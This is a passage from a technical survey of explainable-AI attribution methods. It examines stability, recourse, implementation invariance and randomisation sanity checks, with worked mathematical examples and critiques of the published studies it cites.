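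Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, treat inconsistent attributions as a possible fault in the network. When a photograph is flipped, a classifier may still predict the right class but start relying on an irrelevant region. To try to correct this, they first search for a small set of image regions that is enough for the prediction, adding one region at a time. They then fine-tune the network so that the same search on the transformed image selects the corresponding regions in the same order.

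On a 100-class set of photographs, this raised a measure of attribution stability from 0.14 to 0.27 for one network and lowered its accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. On a larger set with 1,000 classes, accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another. These gains are small, and attributions with a stability of 0.27 are far from consistent. Jiao and colleagues also warn against training on maps that don't reflect what the network uses, because the network could learn to produce matching maps while relying on different evidence.

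*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) changes the explanation instead of the network. It deals with vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and often produce attributions with a visible grid. The method makes 50 versions of the image, each slightly rotated and shifted, with a little noise added. For each version, it computes how the network weights each pixel and undoes the movement, then it averages the results. This is the equivariant average described above, restricted to small movements. The averaging keeps patterns that move with the object and tends to cancel those tied to the grid.

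On one transformer, the pixel with the highest attribution fell inside the object in 65.8% of tests, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method. On another transformer, the gain was less than two percentage points. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to similar tests because a network may legitimately use an object's surroundings. A map that fits the object better is therefore not necessarily more faithful to the network.

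Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns contribute to the network's behaviour, but remove them because they are much the same for every image and so explain little about any particular one. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know which part of a bird led to its classification. But it would mislead a developer who wants to know whether the prediction depends on where the patch boundaries fall, because averaging removes the evidence of that dependence.

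*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies symmetry to a network's internal activations and keeps this information separate. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes another network's activations as combinations of a few learned components. The equivariant version learns components that stay the same when the input is transformed, and matrices that describe how the activations change. The description can then be invariant even when the activations aren't, if a single matrix can capture a transformation's effect on the activations for every input. The paper presents this condition as a hypothesis for ordinary networks, but networks with a built-in symmetry have an exact rule for how their activations transform.

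## If the model's output changes little, must the explanation change little?

Few inputs have an exact symmetry, but most have close neighbours with nearly the same prediction. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two patients with identical symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis, for whom a clinician would expect similar explanations. Subhash and colleagues point out that people often apply an explanation of one input to others that look similar, so they may make a wrong decision if the explanation changes quickly between them.

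Whether attributions change slowly depends on the method as well as the model. Baseline Shapley attributions change slowly if the model's output does, but attributions from gradient methods change slowly only if the model's slope does.

### Measures of stability

The usual measure is Lipschitz continuity. A function $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x) - g(y)\| \leq L\,\|x - y\| \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

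so $L$ limits how fast $g$ can change. Sarpong and Commey list an axiom that requires the attributions to be Lipschitz with some finite constant, and it has no condition on the model.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use a local version, because they see no reason to compare the explanations of very distant inputs. They search a small neighbourhood of the explicand for the largest ratio

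$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \leq \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

For categorical data, where a tiny change has no meaning, they search only among the actual records. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and measure the largest change itself, which they call max-sensitivity:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \leq r} \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|.$$

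Sampling an input's neighbours at random can give a robust estimate of an explanation's sensitivity. An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect score, so low sensitivity cannot be the only goal.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods and found most of them unstable. A barely visible change to one photograph of a dog moved a network's probability for the breed from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient maps looked very different. Their results on tabular data are harder to interpret. The models there were random forests, whose output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees, so some of the large changes in attributions may have been correct. Random sampling in LIME and SHAP may also have inflated the estimates of instability, because the formula divides any difference between runs by the small distance between inputs.

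Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's verbal definition requires explanations to be stable only under input changes too slight to alter the prediction much. Their formula omits this condition, and for some methods the condition would not be enough anyway.

### Small outputs and steep slopes

The outputs of the model $f(x) = 0.01\sin(1000x)$ differ by at most 0.02. Its gradient is $10\cos(1000x)$, which changes from 10 at $x = 0$ to −10 at $x = \pi/1000$, about 0.003 away, even though the output is zero at both points.

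A gradient is stable only if the slope itself changes slowly. If the second derivative is never larger than $M$ in size, then

$$|f'(x) - f'(y)| = \left|\int_y^x f''(t)\,dt\right| \leq M\,|x - y|.$$

In the example, $M$ is 10,000. With several features, the matrix of second derivatives replaces $f''$, and $M$ bounds the model's curvature. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) traces the instability of gradient explanations of neural networks to this kind of curvature.

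With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both give the single feature in this example $f(x) - f(0)$, which is never larger than 0.01. With two features, Integrated Gradients attributions can change a lot even when the output changes little. The table shows the attributions for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at two neighbouring inputs, also with a baseline of zero.

| | $(1,\ 1.001)$ | $(1.001,\ 1)$ |
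|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ |
| Baseline Shapley | $(1/2,\ 1/2)$ | $(1/2,\ 1/2)$ |

The function has a kink where $x_1 = x_2$, and the paths to the two inputs run along opposite sides of it. Kinks are common in practice, because many networks consist of linear functions and the function $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLU. For a model without kinks, whose gradient is never longer than $G$ and whose curvature is at most $M$, the Integrated Gradients attributions satisfy

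$$|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(y)| \leq \left(G + \tfrac{1}{2}M\,|y_i - x'_i|\right)\|x - y\|.$$

The first term comes from the change in the feature's distance from the baseline, and the second from the change in the gradient along the path. The factor of $1/2$ arises because the two paths start at the same point, so on average they are half as far apart as their endpoints.

### Methods that compare outputs

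Baseline Shapley is more stable because it averages differences between outputs instead of using slopes. Suppose $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ and the baseline is fixed. Let $v_x$ be the baseline value function for the explicand $x$.

1. Moving the explicand from $y$ to $x$ changes the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$ by $\bigl(v_x(S \cup \{i\}) - v_y(S \cup \{i\})\bigr) - \bigl(v_x(S) - v_y(S)\bigr)$.
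2. Each bracket compares two inputs that have the same baseline values outside the set, so they are no further apart than $x$ and $y$. Each bracket is therefore at most $L\|x - y\|$ in size, and their difference is at most twice that.
3. The attribution is a weighted average of marginal contributions, so it has the same bound: $|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(y)| \leq 2L\,\|x - y\|$.

The same steps show that if no two outputs of a model differ by more than 0.02, no attribution can change by more than 0.04. Both bounds also hold for Marginal Shapley because it averages Baseline Shapley over many baselines. For the whole vector of $n$ attributions, the constant is at most $2L\sqrt{n}$, or $20L$ with 100 features.

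The derivation works only if the model's output changes slowly around every input used in the derivation, including inputs that combine values from the explicand and the baseline. Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 for anyone who has a guarantor or an income of at least \$30,000, and 0 for everyone else. The baseline is no income and no guarantor. If the income of an applicant with a guarantor rises from \$29,999 to \$30,000, the output stays at 1, but the attributions to income and guarantor change from $(0, 1)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$. This jump is informative because the applicant no longer needs the guarantor.

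For conditional Shapley attributions to change gradually, the data must also change gradually. Suppose half the people in a dataset are over 65. At every age above 65, 90% of people receive a pension, and at every age below 65, 10% do. A model outputs 1 for people with a pension and 0 for the rest. For someone with a pension, conditional Shapley gives age an attribution of −0.2 just before their 65th birthday and 0.2 just after it. The model ignores age, but learning the person's age lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first case and raises it to 0.9 in the second.

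Khan and colleagues gave a probabilistic version of the bound for Baseline Shapley, because the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is hard to compute. They assume that, for two records drawn from the data and at most a distance $r$ apart, the model's outputs satisfy the Lipschitz condition with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. They define a method's astuteness as the probability that its attributions for two such records differ by at most $\lambda\|x - y\|$. With absent features set to zero and $\lambda = 2L\sqrt{n}$, they prove that Shapley values have astuteness of at least $1 - \beta$.

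The number $\beta$ can be larger than $\alpha$, because the proof also uses inputs with some features set to zero. According to Khan and colleagues, $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ if inputs with a feature at exactly zero are rare in the data. The bank's model is a counterexample. If 99.9% of applicants have a guarantor, the output is the same for almost every pair of similar applicants, so $\alpha$ is tiny. But the attributions jump for every pair with incomes on either side of \$30,000, and such pairs could be common. When inputs without a guarantor are rare, we can infer almost nothing about the model's behaviour on them from its smoothness on the data.

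The practical conclusion, that smoother models have more stable explanations, has better support. Khan and colleagues found that making networks smoother during training raised the astuteness of three kinds of methods on simulated and real data. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived upper bounds for methods that remove features, and their experiments agreed. However, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) trained networks that produce their own explanations, with a penalty for unstable ones, and found a trade-off between stability and accuracy.

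### Models that change abruptly

For a complete method, there is also a limit on how stable the attributions can be. Their sum must change by exactly as much as the output does, and with $n$ features this implies

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \geq \frac{|f(x) - f(y)|}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

When the income of an applicant without a guarantor reaches \$30,000, the bank's output jumps from 0 to 1, so the attributions of any complete method must jump too. A Lipschitz requirement with no condition on the model is therefore incompatible with completeness. Attributions that rose gradually with income would also hide the threshold, which is probably what the applicant most wants to know.

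Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise a similar doubt about their own requirement. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise that differs from image to image. They think it reasonable for the explanation to include this noise when the goal is debugging. When the goal is to understand the phenomenon that the model predicts, they want the explanation to leave the noise out, which may require it to be more stable than the model. This resembles the earlier dispute over whether attributions should be true to the model or true to the data.

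Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's stability determines the stability of its explanations, so a stable model already has stable explanations. For other models, averaging over nearby inputs makes explanations more stable, but Tan and Tian argue that it can also make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) had shown that SmoothGrad is Lipschitz, with a constant that grows with the model's largest gradient and shrinks as the noise increases, but doesn't depend on the number of features.

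Yeh and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that moderate smoothing makes explanations more faithful as well as more stable. They measure faithfulness by applying a random change $I$ to the input and comparing the effect that the attributions imply with the actual effect. The average squared error is the infidelity:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

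The two results are compatible because infidelity depends on the size of the changes to the input. For $0.01\sin(1000x)$ at $x = 0$, the gradient is 10, while SmoothGrad is practically zero if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The table compares the effect each implies with the actual effect.

| Increase in $x$ | Actual change in output | Implied by gradient | Implied by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
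| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 1 | 0 |

Smoothing makes the explanation worse for tiny changes and much better for larger ones, so a researcher who claims that stability helps or harms faithfulness has to specify which changes matter.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that looking for robust interpretations should help find ones that accurately reflect a model's reasoning. Robustness may be useful as one check among several, but on its own it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

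### Constant explanations in linear regions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, propose a requirement stricter than stability, which they call weak dependence. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function $w^\top x + b$ within each one. Weak dependence requires the explanation to depend only on $w$ and $b$, so it must be the same for every input in a region. The gradient satisfies this because it equals $w$ throughout the region. The requirement is appealing because a small change to a feature has the same effect on the output everywhere in the region.

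Completeness rules out attributions that are constant within a region, because their sum would also be constant. The sum must equal $f(x) - f(x')$, which changes as $x$ moves through the region unless $w$ is zero. The contradiction arises even for the one-feature model $f(x) = x$.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a conflict with a much weaker form of completeness, which requires only that some formula can recover the output from the explanation and the input. The gradient meets this requirement for any linear model without a constant term, because the output is $w^\top x$. With $n$ features, a region's linear function has $n + 1$ parameters, but the explanation has only $n$ entries, so two different functions must share an explanation. No formula can then recover the outputs of both throughout the region. This proof assumes that the explanation varies continuously with the parameters, since otherwise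 one entry could store two numbers by interleaving their digits. They also prove a version with a baseline, except when the explicand and baseline are in the same region, because the constant term $b$ then cancels.

Their example is a model that computes $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the Integrated Gradients attributions, with a baseline of zero, at three points where both features are greater than 1.

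| Explicand | Output | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,\ 1.5)$ | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| $(2,\ 2)$ | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| $(4,\ 4)$ | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive, because the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ at all three points. But Integrated Gradients accounts for the whole change in output from the baseline. Every path first crosses the region where $x_2$ has the larger effect, which gives $x_1$ a credit of 1 and $x_2$ a credit of 3. After that, $x_1$ gains credit three times as fast as $x_2$, and their credits are equal at $(2, 2)$.

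Weak dependence also conflicts with stability. An explanation that is constant within every region can change only by jumping at a border. In the example, the gradient jumps from $(1, 3)$ to $(3, 1)$. Without jumps, such an explanation would have to be the same for every input.

To satisfy both of their requirements, Srinivas and Fleuret also give attributions to the network's biases, the constants that its neurons add. For a ReLU network with biases $b$, the output is exactly

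$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x + \nabla_b f(x)^\top b.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues criticised gradient methods using the model $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. At $x = 2$, the feature gets an attribution of 0, and the first constant in the formula gets the whole output of 1. The explanation is now complete in the weaker sense, but it still doesn't show that raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raised the output. It also has an extra number for every bias. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these numbers into a single map for display and acknowledge that such a map cannot satisfy both requirements.

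### Explanations for people who want a different outcome

An explanation that has to offer recourse, meaning that it shows people how to get a better decision, may have to jump even when the model is very smooth. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, assume that a person can move their features by at most a distance $\delta$ and wants an improvement of at least $\tau$. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some reachable input achieves this improvement, the attribution vector points towards such an input. The vector can have any positive length, and if no reachable input achieves the improvement, it can be anything.

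They prove that for a very wide range of goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. To see why, suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$ and a person wants to raise the output by 0.5 but can change $x$ by at most 1.

1. Moving left by 1 changes the output by $(x - 1)^2 - x^2 = 1 - 2x$, which is enough if $x \leq 0.25$.
2. Moving right by 1 changes it by $1 + 2x$, which is enough if $x \geq -0.25$.
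3. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere between.
4. A zero attribution points nowhere, but everyone in that interval can reach their goal, so the method is not recourse sensitive.

SmoothGrad gives the attribution $2x$ for this model. This attribution is stable and fails only at $x = 0$, where it gives no direction even though either direction would work.

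Fokkema and colleagues show the same failure with a program that checks profile pictures. It rejects a picture if the contrast is too low. Contrast is the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and the average brightness of the background. If the two are equally bright, making the background lighter or darker would increase the contrast. For one such picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps, and following them would not have changed the contrast.

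Integrated Gradients can also fail for a reason unrelated to stability. For the model $e^{-x^2}$ with baseline zero, its attribution is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative on both sides of zero. Lowering the output with a small change from $x = 3$ requires increasing $x$, but the attribution's negative sign, read as a direction, would mean decreasing it. The attribution correctly gives the change in output from the baseline, but it doesn't show which way to move $x$.

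Recourse and continuity are compatible for some models. Fokkema and colleagues prove that a method that points to the nearest acceptable input is continuous and recourse sensitive if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays in the set. The method works for linear classifiers, but not for a classifier that accepts everything outside a circle, because inputs on opposite sides of the centre have to move in opposite directions to be accepted, however close together they are.

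When the two requirements conflict, Fokkema and colleagues give priority to recourse. They suggest that an explanation could list every direction that works instead of choosing one. In the $x^2$ example, people between −0.25 and 0.25 would see both directions and everyone else would see one. Crossing either boundary would add or remove a direction but never reverse the advice.

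## If two networks compute the same function, must they get the same explanation?

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that they must, and call the requirement implementation invariance. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, however much their layers and weights differ. The axiom requires functionally equivalent networks to have the same attributions:

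$$f(z) = g(z)\ \text{for every input } z \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(f, x, x') = \phi(g, x, x').$$

Models that agree only on the data fall outside the axiom.

Equivalent networks are easy to make. In a ReLU network, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output. We can also swap two neurons in a layer, together with their connections.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the explanations should match, because attribution means assigning credit for an output to the input features, and this definition doesn't refer to the network's internals. They also give a practical reason. A network may have more parameters than it needs to represent its function, so several sets of weights can produce the same function, and training may end at any of them depending on where it started. If the attributions differed, a loan applicant's explanation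 would depend on which weights training happened to reach, even though this had no effect on any decision.

Any method that uses only the model's outputs satisfies the axiom. These methods include LIME and the Shapley value with the baseline, marginal or conditional value function.

### Passing credit back through the layers

Gradients also satisfy the axiom, because of the chain rule. If a feature $x$ affects the output $y$ through a neuron $u$, then

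$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{dy}{du}\cdot\frac{du}{dx}.$$

The chain rule lets a program compute a network's gradient one layer at a time by multiplying the layers' derivatives. Dividing the same function into different layers changes these derivatives but not their product, which is the gradient of the whole function. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad satisfy implementation invariance because they average gradients.

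DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also work backwards from the output, but they replace gradients with what Sundararajan and colleagues call discrete gradients. DeepLIFT takes the change in a neuron's output between baseline and explicand and divides it by the change in the neuron's input. This larger step avoids the flat regions where a gradient misses a feature's effect. The price is that the attributions can depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

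$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The networks compute the same function and differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after applying the inner ReLU to $x_1$. The order makes no difference when $x_1$ is at least 1. When $x_1$ is smaller, the value inside the outer ReLU is never positive, so both networks output 0.

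At $(3, 1)$ the output is 1, and at the baseline $(0, 0)$ it is 0. DeepLIFT works as follows.

1. In $f$, the value inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is $1/2$.
2. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ rises by 3, which gives $x_1$ an attribution of $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ rises by 1 and has a minus sign, which gives $x_2$ an attribution of −0.5.
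3. In $g$, the value inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises by 2, so $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets −1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides each neuron's credit among its inputs in proportion to what each input adds to the neuron. If it gives no credit to the constants, it produces the same numbers.

| Method | Attributions for $f$ | Attributions for $g$ |
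|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ |
| Baseline Shapley | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(3,\ -1)$ | $(3,\ -1)$ |
| DeepLIFT | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(2,\ -1)$ |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(2,\ -1)$ |

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by claiming that the chain rule doesn't hold for ratios of differences. It does hold for a single chain of neurons, because the middle difference cancels, so the inequality in their paper is an equality. The failure arises when there are several features, because many sets of ratios can then account for the same total change, and the set DeepLIFT uses depends on the values inside the network. Its attributions for the two networks both sum to 1 but divide that total differently among the features.

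The example depends on its constants. If there are no constants and the baseline is zero, a ReLU's ratio is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, which is the same as its gradient. DeepLIFT then gives the same result as gradient times input, which satisfies the axiom. Sarpong and Commey list the same equivalence for a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Guided backpropagation, another layer-by-layer method, computes the gradient but discards any negative signal that comes back to a ReLU. In both $f$ and $g$, the signal that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive, so $x_2$ gets zero for every input, even where raising $x_2$ lowers the output. The method also violates implementation invariance. We can replace $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with $-x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$, which has the same value for every $x_2$. The negative signal then reaches $x_2$ without passing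 through a ReLU, so at $(3, 1)$ the result for $x_2$ changes from 0 to −1.

### Explaining how a network computes its answer

Someone who wants to know how a network works may reject the axiom. Subhash and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that captures the model's true decision-making process. Two networks can compute the same function by different processes, and an explanation that is faithful in this sense should distinguish them.

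For example, these two networks both compute the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad B = (x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

At $(1, 3)$ both networks output 2, and Integrated Gradients with baseline zero gives $(-1, 3)$ for both. But deleting the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ reduces the output of $A$ to 0 and the output of $B$ to −2. Functionally equivalent networks respond in the same way to changes in their inputs, but they can respond differently to changes in their parts, which matter to anyone who wants to edit a network or remove neurons.

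DeepLIFT's attributions for $f$ and $g$ differ because of a real difference in mechanism, but that doesn't vindicate the method. Nobody could learn from $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(2, -1)$ that one network subtracts 1 earlier than the other, because a list with one number per input feature can't show the order of a network's operations.

Attributions to internal components can reflect a network's mechanism. We can treat the neurons in one layer as the features and the rest of the network as the model. In $A$, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ then gets an attribution of 2 at $(1, 3)$. In $B$ it gets 4, and the direct term $x_1 - x_2$ gets −2. Researchers can trace a language model's prediction back through its layers in the same way. Each step can satisfy implementation invariance, because the axiom requires equal attributions only when the parts of the networks above the chosen layer compute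 the same function. The explanation as a whole depends on the mechanism, because $A$ and $B$ compute different functions of their hidden neurons.

Mechanistic interpretability goes further and tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms for judging whether a description of such an algorithm is valid. It applies them to two small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The other decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has five true-or-false variables and ten clauses, and each clause contains two of the variables or their negations.

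The second task shows why computing the same function isn't enough here. Five variables have only 32 combinations of values, so a network can solve the problem by trying them all. Another solver could follow implications from clause to clause, for example by inferring that one variable must be true because another is false. Both would give the right answer for every formula, but only one of these methods would describe the network. The axioms therefore concern whether the mechanisms are the same. The paper presents evidence that its descriptions of both transformers satisfy the axioms, but acknowledges that such small models may not be useful in practice.

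Demanding sameness of mechanism is reasonable only if we can determine what a network's mechanism is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to enumerate every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. By the field's own criteria, the explanations were not unique in any respect that they tested:

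- several circuits, which are parts of the network, could reproduce its behaviour;
- a single circuit could have several interpretations;
- several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects;
- a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's internal activity.

If two neurons each detect that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true, and the output is true when either neuron is active, we can delete either one without changing the output. Each neuron alone is therefore a circuit that explains the output. We can also interpret each neuron in more than one way, for instance as "both are true" or as "at least two are true".

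This weakens the case against implementation invariance. Two analysts could study the same network and give different accounts of its mechanism that both pass the tests. A difference between the explanations of two equivalent networks would then be poor evidence that the networks work differently. The network's computation is not in doubt, since anyone can read off every weight, but the current criteria don't determine which simplified description of it is correct. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of validation, which might rule out some of these descriptions.

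### Must a different network get a different explanation?

A method can satisfy implementation invariance without using the network at all. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph, gives the same map for every network. Researchers therefore also want explanations to change when the network changes.

An exact axiom that different models must get different explanations would be too strong. The models $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ and $5x_1 + x_2$ both have attributions $(10, 4)$ at $(2, 4)$ with baseline zero, as we saw earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) require only that the explanation of a trained network differ substantially from that of a randomised one, and they have two tests for this.

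The parameter test replaces the trained weights with random ones and compares the saliency maps before and after. One version randomises a single layer at a time. Another, called cascading randomisation, starts at the output and works down until no trained weights remain.

The label test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a second network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network memorises more than 95% of the shuffled labels but does no better than chance on new images. If an explanation of a medical scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

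Adebayo and colleagues describe the parameter test as checking whether a method is sensitive to the model's parameters. Taken literally, that description conflicts with implementation invariance, because doubling some weights and halving others can change the parameters without changing the function. In most cases the test avoids this conflict because randomizing the weights also changes the function.

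They ran the parameter test on a large photograph classifier and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and images of clothing. They used the smaller networks for the label test. The table includes GradCAM, which produces a coarse map by using gradients to weight the activity in a network's last convolutional layer.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
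| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Map looks similar, but the signs change | Map looks similar, but the signs change |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation, also failed the parameter test. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the failing methods cannot help with tasks such as debugging, which depend on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation thus appears to respond to the wrong changes in a network, since rewiring the network without changing its function can alter the result, while randomizing the weights barely affects the maps.

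For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Suppose an image has three pixels, $(0, 1, 4)$, and the gradient is $(3, 2, 1)$ for the trained network and $(-1, -3, -1)$ for the random one. Gradient times input then gives $(0, 2, 4)$ and $(0, -3, -4)$. The absolute values have the same order, so the two maps look alike on a display that ignores signs, but the signed values have opposite orders. In the experiments, the rank correlation of the signed maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

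Some of the remaining similarity is correct. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel zero, whatever the network.

A network's architecture can also leave a visible pattern in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that applies the same small filter at every position, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform region, this is the same for every pixel, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the set of active ReLUs changes and the gradient changes with it. A gradient map can therefore show the outline of an object even if the network has learned nothing.

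### What the randomisation tests measure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so the right map for a trained network highlights it. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, so any similarity between the two networks' maps may come from the picture rather than the method.

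In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers explain. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to compare maps across several tasks $t$ that could have produced the image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\bigl(\phi(f_t, x) - \phi(f_0, x)\bigr),$$

where $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $f_0$ is an untrained one. They designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something that an untrained one would respond to.

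In one experiment, researchers added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another experiment, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, and their maps looked different for untrained ones.

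These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't show that it is safe to use on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld accept the basic demand that an explanation depend on the model, but they worry that a careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

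Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One of the usual measures of similarity between two maps, $A$ and $B$, is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between corresponding patches of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. A method that ignored the network and returned new random noise each time would get an almost perfect score, because the covariance would be zero on average and the factor would be close to zero. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, so the gradient's good result may be partly due to the noise in its maps.

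Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the top should leave some of the explanation unchanged. Write the network as $f(x) = c(e(x))$, where $e$ is the lower layers and $c$ is the upper layers. If $e$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does $c(e(x))$, whether the weights in $c$ are trained or random. The dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero in both cases, so a method can get a better score on such pixels only by violating the axiom.

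In one experiment, the first 12 layers of a photograph classifier were kept and the rest were randomised. Layer-wise relevance propagation still treated grass and the surface of a lake as irrelevant, and still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish. Similar maps can be excused when the lower layers keep their trained weights, but that doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps were still the same after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer.

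Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, the outputs for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. If the function has hardly changed, a good explanation shouldn't change much either. A fairer test would compare the change in the attribution maps with the change in the network's outputs.

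The randomisation tests also conflict with another common check, which ranks the methods in roughly the reverse order. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions with the highest attributions and measured how much the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Blurring shares the weakness of other tests that alter the image. A method that merely finds the main object could also do well, because hiding the object would lower the score of almost any good classifier.

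Researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between its maps as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the network's weights, because maps of random noise could have been even less similar.

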